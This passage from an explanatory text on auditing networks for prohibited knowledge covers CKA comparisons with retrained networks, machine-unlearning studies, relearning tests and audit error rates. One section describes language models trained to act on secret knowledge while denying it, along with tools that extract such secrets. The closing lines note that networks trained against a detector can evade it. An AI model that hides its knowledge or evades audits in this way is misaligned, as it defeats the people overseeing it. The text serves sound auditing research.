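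Congruity gives the partial model the same score as no model at all, because *g* always distinguishes the reference's variants from the audited network's. Real scores may fall less sharply, as they did for the sorting algorithms, which share one step and differ in others. The score in the table would return to 1 if the auditor used only inputs with the same value of *g* and centered the activations before computing it. For beliefs, the auditor could use stories that test only whether a character saw an event, and leave out those that also require working out what the character wants.

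## Setting thresholds and measuring error rates on networks with known contents

A CKA of 0.8 can come from a network that models the prohibited domain or from one that doesn't. To interpret the score, an auditor has to run the same test on networks whose contents are known, some with the domain and some without it, and compare the two groups' scores. The auditor can then choose a threshold and estimate the test's detection rate, which is how often it flags networks that have the domain, and its false alarm rate, which is how often it flags networks that don't. A threshold that gives a higher detection rate usually gives a higher false alarm rate too.

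Clean networks are hard to obtain for human psychology, because almost any text that could train a capable language model has something to do with people. They are easier to obtain for image classes, because a developer can train one network on photographs of many kinds of object and another on the same photographs without the aeroplanes. Most of the evidence therefore comes from research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training data from a finished network. Researchers usually judge an unlearning method by how closely its result matches a network retrained without that data.

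### How similar is a network that never saw the classes?

In *Erase at the Core*, Lee, Kim and Kim (2026) trained one image network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and another from scratch without 100 of those classes. They then used CKA to measure how similar the two networks' last hidden layers were on test images from the missing classes, on a scale of 0 to 100. The second network labelled none of these images correctly, yet the score was 78.65 when the missing classes were those most similar to a separate collection of bird photographs, and 86.19 when they were chosen at random.

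The features that distinguish the other 900 classes probably describe the missing ones quite well too. A network that has learned about fur, wings and wheels will group many unfamiliar objects sensibly. An auditor who treated any score above 50 as a sign of the forbidden classes would have accused both retrained networks. (A third, of a different design, scored 89.29, but it had started from weights trained on a larger version of ImageNet and may already have met the missing classes there.)

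CKA with the original network can also be too low. Lee and colleagues designed an unlearning method that pushes a network's activations away from the original's. With random classes, it lowered CKA to 38.68, compared with 86.19 for true retraining. They ranked methods by a combined score that rises as CKA with the original falls, and theirs came first with 85.75. By the same formula, the retrained network, which was supposed to be the standard for the ten unlearning methods, would score only about 57 and rank behind four of them.

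Lee and colleagues also tested whether the networks' activations could still tell bird species apart. They gave each bird photograph a species according to its five nearest labelled neighbours in activation space. These are the results after removing the 100 classes most similar to the bird photographs:

| Network | CKA with the original | Birds identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 43.0% |
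| Retrained without the classes | 78.65 | 22.8% |
| Lee and colleagues' method | 77.89 | 45.5% |
| SCRUB | 64.48 | 23.5% |

SCRUB is an older unlearning method that trains a network to imitate the original on the retained data and to differ from it on the rest. Lee and colleagues' method is an almost perfect substitute for retraining when judged by CKA, yet its network identifies birds slightly better than the original does. SCRUB's network nearly matches a retrained network's bird score, even though its CKA score does not match. Some of this result may reflect general damage, because SCRUB also lowered the network's accuracy by about 12 points on the classes it was meant to keep. Still, an auditor who relied on matching CKA scores to enforce a rule against modelling birds would have cleared the wrong network.

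### Ten retrained networks as a yardstick

An auditor needs more than one retrained network to measure how much clean networks differ from one another. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained ten on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, leaving out the aeroplanes and using a different random seed for each network. The networks did not represent aeroplane images identically, and CKA between pairs of them mostly fell between 0.777 and 0.836.

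Their test of another network has three steps:

1. Compare the network with the retrained ones and check whether its score falls outside the range found among the retrained pairs.
2. Redraw the set of retrained networks at random, allowing repeats, and recompute the range. Do this 10,000 times. (Statisticians call this bootstrapping, and it shows how much the range depends on which ten networks happened to be trained.)
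3. Return "detected" if the network falls outside the range in at least 95 percent of the rounds, "no signature" if it does so in at most 5 percent, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

Yong and colleagues applied this to six measures. Two were CKA on the forgotten images and CKA on the retained images. Two compared the direction in which unlearning moved the average activations with the direction in which retraining moved them. The last two were the parts of CKA on the forgotten images that lay along that direction and perpendicular to it.

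The control for the test was another retrained network that was not used to set the ranges. It scored 0.800 on the forgotten images and fell outside the range in only 0.09 percent of the rounds. The table compares it with the original network and several unlearned ones. SSD, Amnesiac and POUR-P are unlearning methods, and SSD works by weakening the weights that matter most to the forgotten data. The last column gives the accuracy on aeroplanes of a linear probe trained on all ten classes.

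| Network | Aeroplanes labelled correctly | CKA with the retrained networks | Aeroplanes found by a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out retrained | 0% | 0.800 | 45% |
| Original | 98.7% | 0.580 | 98% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 0.517 | 46% |
| SSD | 0% | 0.603 | 70% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 0.627 | 83% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 0.087 | 75% |

The test returned "detected" for both SCRUB and SSD on all six measures, although both look perfect if one checks only their networks' answers. SCRUB's network resembles the retrained networks even less than the original network does, which was never made to forget anything.

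Yong and colleagues draw a conclusion only when a network falls outside the range, which means it differs from retrained networks by more than chance variation in training explains. When a network falls inside the range, the test has found no such difference, but this doesn't certify that the class is gone. The network could still differ at another layer, or in a way that none of the six measures detects.

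A "detected" result shows only that the network differs from networks that never saw aeroplanes, which can happen for several reasons. One method, UNSIR, scored 0.017 because it had damaged the network so badly that the network afterwards labelled only 28 percent of the retained images correctly. To conclude that a network still models the class, an auditor also needs reference networks known to contain the class in some disguised form, to learn how they differ from networks that never saw it.

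The probe results should also be compared with those from a network that never trained on aeroplanes. A probe on such a network finds 45 percent of the aeroplanes, well above the 10 percent expected from guessing among ten classes. By this standard, SCRUB passes and SSD fails. Le, Peng and colleagues (2025) designed POUR-P to remove the forgotten class's direction from the last hidden layer. In *POUR*, they proved that this is optimal if each class's activations cluster tightly around a single direction and the directions are evenly spaced. In Yong and colleagues' experiment, however, a new probe still found 83 percent of the aeroplanes after the removal.

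The two papers also show that a threshold set in one laboratory can't be reused in another. Both compared an original network with retrained ones on the forgotten class of CIFAR-10, using versions of ResNet-18. Le and colleagues got a CKA of 0.26, and Yong and colleagues got 0.58. An auditor who concluded from Le and colleagues' set-up that any score above 0.5 is probably clean would have cleared Yong and colleagues' untouched original. Le and colleagues altered the network's first layers, while Yong and colleagues started all their networks from weights trained on a related set of photographs. Either choice might account for the gap. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, Le and colleagues got 0.60.

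Yong and colleagues' ten networks took just under one hour of computing on a single processor, but retraining a large language model even once may be prohibitively expensive. A developer can instead repeat the fine-tuning without the forbidden material, but this works only if the pretraining data contained none of it. Yong and colleagues also point out that a concept may not correspond to any definite set of training examples. More computing wouldn't solve this problem, because nobody can retrain a network without those examples until someone decides which ones count. The models trained on filtered biology and medical text come closest to clean references for a whole domain, but filters miss some material.

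### Forgetting that a little training undoes

Marosi and Antal used relearning speed to gauge what their chess networks already contained, and the same measure can also test networks that have undergone unlearning. Yong and colleagues trained each network repeatedly on five aeroplane photographs and counted the passes until it recognised 90 percent of unseen aeroplanes.

| Network | Runs that succeeded | Passes needed | Accuracy on other classes afterwards |
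|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | none succeeded | – |

POUR-D is a version of POUR that also retrains the earlier layers. Most of the retrained networks in the first row also recovered, so an auditor can't take recovery alone as proof that the class had survived. The SSD and POUR-D networks stood out because they recovered sooner and kept most of their other abilities. SCRUB's networks recovered fastest, but their recovery is the weakest evidence, because a network that gets 90 percent of aeroplanes right and everything else wrong has probably just learned to call everything an aeroplane. Of the networks in the table, Amnesiac's were furthest from the retrained ones as measured by CKA, and they never recovered within the limit. With only three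 runs for each method, these differences are suggestive at best.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, sorted forgetting in language models into four kinds, according to whether it also damages retained knowledge (they call this catastrophic) and whether brief further training reverses it. In one experiment, they put Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, through 100 successive deletion requests for scientific abstracts and computer code. They used gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to make predictions of the unwanted text worse. Accuracy fell from 78.9 to 9.1 percent on that text and from 65.5 to 6.2 percent on retained text. Brief training on the deleted text alone raised these to 80.0 and 65.0 percent.

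The model's collapse was therefore catastrophic but reversible. There was already a sign of this in its internal activations, since CKA with the original model stays close to 1 when forgetting is reversible. Xu and colleagues explain that a small change to the weights near the output can ruin a model's predictions while leaving its earlier layers nearly intact. When they made each update six times as large, accuracy on the deleted text fell to 0 and recovered only to 2.1 percent, and CKA stayed low. Accuracy after unlearning was very low in both cases, but the average distance that the layers' activations had moved was about 12 in the first and 133 in the second, so this distance indicated the outcome before any relearning.

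The model's performance on the retained text recovered without the text being shown again, so most of its general ability must have survived. But there was no retrained model to compare it with, and a model that had never seen the deleted abstracts might also predict them well after training on them. The 80.0 percent figure therefore doesn't establish that the model still held information from the deleted abstracts.

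Xu and colleagues also looked for forgetting that is permanent and does little other damage, as a prohibition would require. A method that alters only the most influential weights came closest. It cut accuracy on the deleted text from 78.9 to 37.8 percent and on retained text from 65.5 to 55.9 percent. Further training on retained text raised accuracy on the deleted text only to 46.9 percent. They call the forgetting "seemingly" irreversible, and the qualifier is justified because they tried to reverse it with retained text and, in another test, unrelated text, but never with the deleted text. In their main experiments, training on a tenth of the deleted text had been enough to restore performance.

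### Forgetting by another route

Matching a retrained network may be too strict a standard for unlearning. Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou (2026), in *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers*, used CKA to compare original, retrained and unlearned versions of image networks layer by layer. The early layers of all three were very similar, and most differences appeared near the output. Even when unlearning had worked well, the unlearned networks were not necessarily more similar to the retrained ones than the originals were. Zhao and colleagues conclude that successful forgetting doesn't require a network to reproduce the internal changes that retraining causes.

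Zhao and colleagues measured success by outputs. They took the differences in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained networks on the forgotten, retained and test images, subtracted each from 1, and multiplied the results, so a perfect match scores 1. Their best method scored 0.975 on one transformer, compared with 0.670 without unlearning. It also did well, at 0.902, when the score replaced accuracy on the forgotten images with an attack that guesses whether an image was in the training data.

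This evidence is less damaging to Yong and colleagues' approach than it first appears. Zhao and colleagues removed 3,000 individual images rather than whole classes. A transformer retrained without those images still labelled about 70 percent of them correctly because it had seen plenty of similar ones, so it had no missing domain for its activations to reveal. Zhao and colleagues also judged success by outputs, so a critic could reply that their networks still held internally what they seemed to have forgotten. Their result does support the modest conclusion that a network's failure to resemble retrained ones is not by itself proof of a hidden model. Amnesiac's failure to relearn aeroplanes also supports this conclusion.

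### Models with planted secrets

Unlearning studies supply networks that should lack something. Other researchers have made networks that certainly contain something and hide it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of language models to act on a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it:

- One knows a secret word, such as "gold", and gives hints about it without ever saying it.
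- One obeys an instruction that arrives in the prompt in an encoded form, and refuses to reveal what it says.
- One gives advice that suits a user of a particular gender, though no prompt or training example states the gender, and claims not to know it.

The third resembles the lending case, since the model uses a protected attribute and its output denies this. Cywiński and colleagues first checked that the models had learned their secrets. For instance, on questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender, the trained model did about as well as an ordinary model that had been given the gender.

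They then gave a smaller language model the output of various tools and asked it to guess the secret. One tool, the logit lens, applies the model's final step to a middle layer, to see which words the model would produce if it stopped there. Another, the sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once, and researchers attach a description to each. When the first model refused to reveal its word, the logit lens listed "gold" among the top candidates, and the autoencoder's active features included references to precious metals. (Cywiński and colleagues picked this example for its clarity.)

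The most successful approach overall was to write the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is", and let the model continue, without examining its internals. This gave the best results in two of the three settings, while the logit lens and sparse autoencoders did best in the third. Cywiński and colleagues also had the model write the user's side of a conversation, which was among the most effective techniques. They took the idea from Marks and colleagues, who had trained a model to conceal a hidden objective and suspected that such a model might conceal less when writing as the user.

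These success rates may not carry over to a real audit. The guessing model was given the kind of secret to look for, and in the gender setting it had only two possible answers. Fine-tuning also added the secrets to finished models in one stage, which may make them easier to find than something a network learned gradually throughout training. To measure the false alarm rate, an auditor would also have to run the same tools on models with no secret and count how often the guessing model named one.

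The gender setting also limits tests based on contrasts, because each model assumes the same gender for every user. An auditor can't train a probe to separate "male" from "female" activations, or swap one for the other, in a network that produces only one kind. The auditor has to compare different models instead, for example one trained to assume users are women and one trained to assume they are men.

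Natural language autoencoders, a method from 2026, can suggest what to look for when an auditor doesn't know. They describe activations in ordinary sentences. One language model takes an activation and writes a description. A second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions. If a description includes the reader's belief that the bridge is safe, the auditor has a hypothesis to test with new passages and interchange interventions.

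Researchers can't grade these descriptions directly because there is no ground truth for what an activation means. A good reconstruction shows that the text carried useful information to the second model, but not that every phrase is true or that the second model uses the words in their ordinary sense. The describing model may also add its own inferences, as a strong probe can. If an activation encodes a first name, for example, the description might mention race even though the audited network never inferred it. Models with planted secrets offer a partial check. Researchers know one fact that the descriptions should mention and can count how often it appears, but they still can't tell whether the rest of each description is accurate.

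### From error rates to a probability

An auditor who knows a test's detection and false alarm rates can work out what a result is worth. The numbers here are illustrative and don't come from any study. Suppose that 10 percent of networks of some kind contain a forbidden model, and that a test flags 80 percent of the networks that contain one and 10 percent of those that don't. Among 1,000 such networks, 100 contain the model and the test flags 80 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 clean ones. The probability that a flagged network contains the model is therefore

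80 / (80 + 90) ≈ 47 percent.

The test passes 20 networks that contain the model and 810 that don't, so the probability for a network that passes is

20 / (20 + 810) ≈ 2.4 percent.

A network that tests positive on this fairly good test is about equally likely to be clean or to represent the prohibited domain, because clean networks are so much more common. A negative result looks reassuring, but only because the detection rate is high.

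| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Probability after a positive | Probability after a negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
| 40% | 10% | 31% | 6.9% |
| 20% | 10% | 18% | 9.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 80% | 1% | 90% | 2.2% |

With a detection rate of 20 percent, a negative result barely changes the initial probability of 10 percent. In the fourth row, the test flags both groups equally often, so neither result changes the probability. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1 percent makes a positive result far more convincing but hardly affects a negative one.

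The starting probability matters just as much, and auditors usually set it by judgement. If the auditor had started at 50 percent, perhaps because the network's task rewards predicting people, a positive result on the first test would raise the probability to 89 percent and a negative result would lower it to 18 percent.

Combining tests helps only if they fail for different reasons. Two positives from independent tests of the first kind would raise the probability from 10 to about 88 percent. RSA and CKA on the same audit inputs are far from independent, because a confound in the inputs can cause false positives in both, so the second positive may add almost nothing. If the auditor runs many tests and reports any alarm, false alarms accumulate. With 20 independent tests, each with a false alarm rate of 10 percent, 88 percent of clean networks would set off at least one. The error rates therefore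 have to describe the whole audit, including any search over layers, and the auditor can measure them only by running the same search on the reference networks.

Estimating error rates reliably requires more reference networks than most studies have. If an auditor sets the threshold at the lowest score among ten clean networks, the next clean network has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring below it. Reducing that chance to 1 in 100 would require 99 clean networks. To be 95 percent confident that a fixed test's false alarm rate is below 10 percent, the auditor would have to run it on 29 new clean networks with no false alarms. Showing with the same confidence that the detection rate is above 80 percent would require 14 networks that contain the domain, with no misses. Yong and colleagues checked their test on one held-out network, and one of the test's six measures was inconclusive.

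These calculations also assume that the audited network resembles the reference networks. A detection rate measured on planted secrets may overstate how often the detector finds knowledge acquired in ordinary training, just as a CKA threshold from one version of ResNet-18 was wrong for another. A network trained against a detector can learn to evade it, so a rate measured on networks without such training may not apply.
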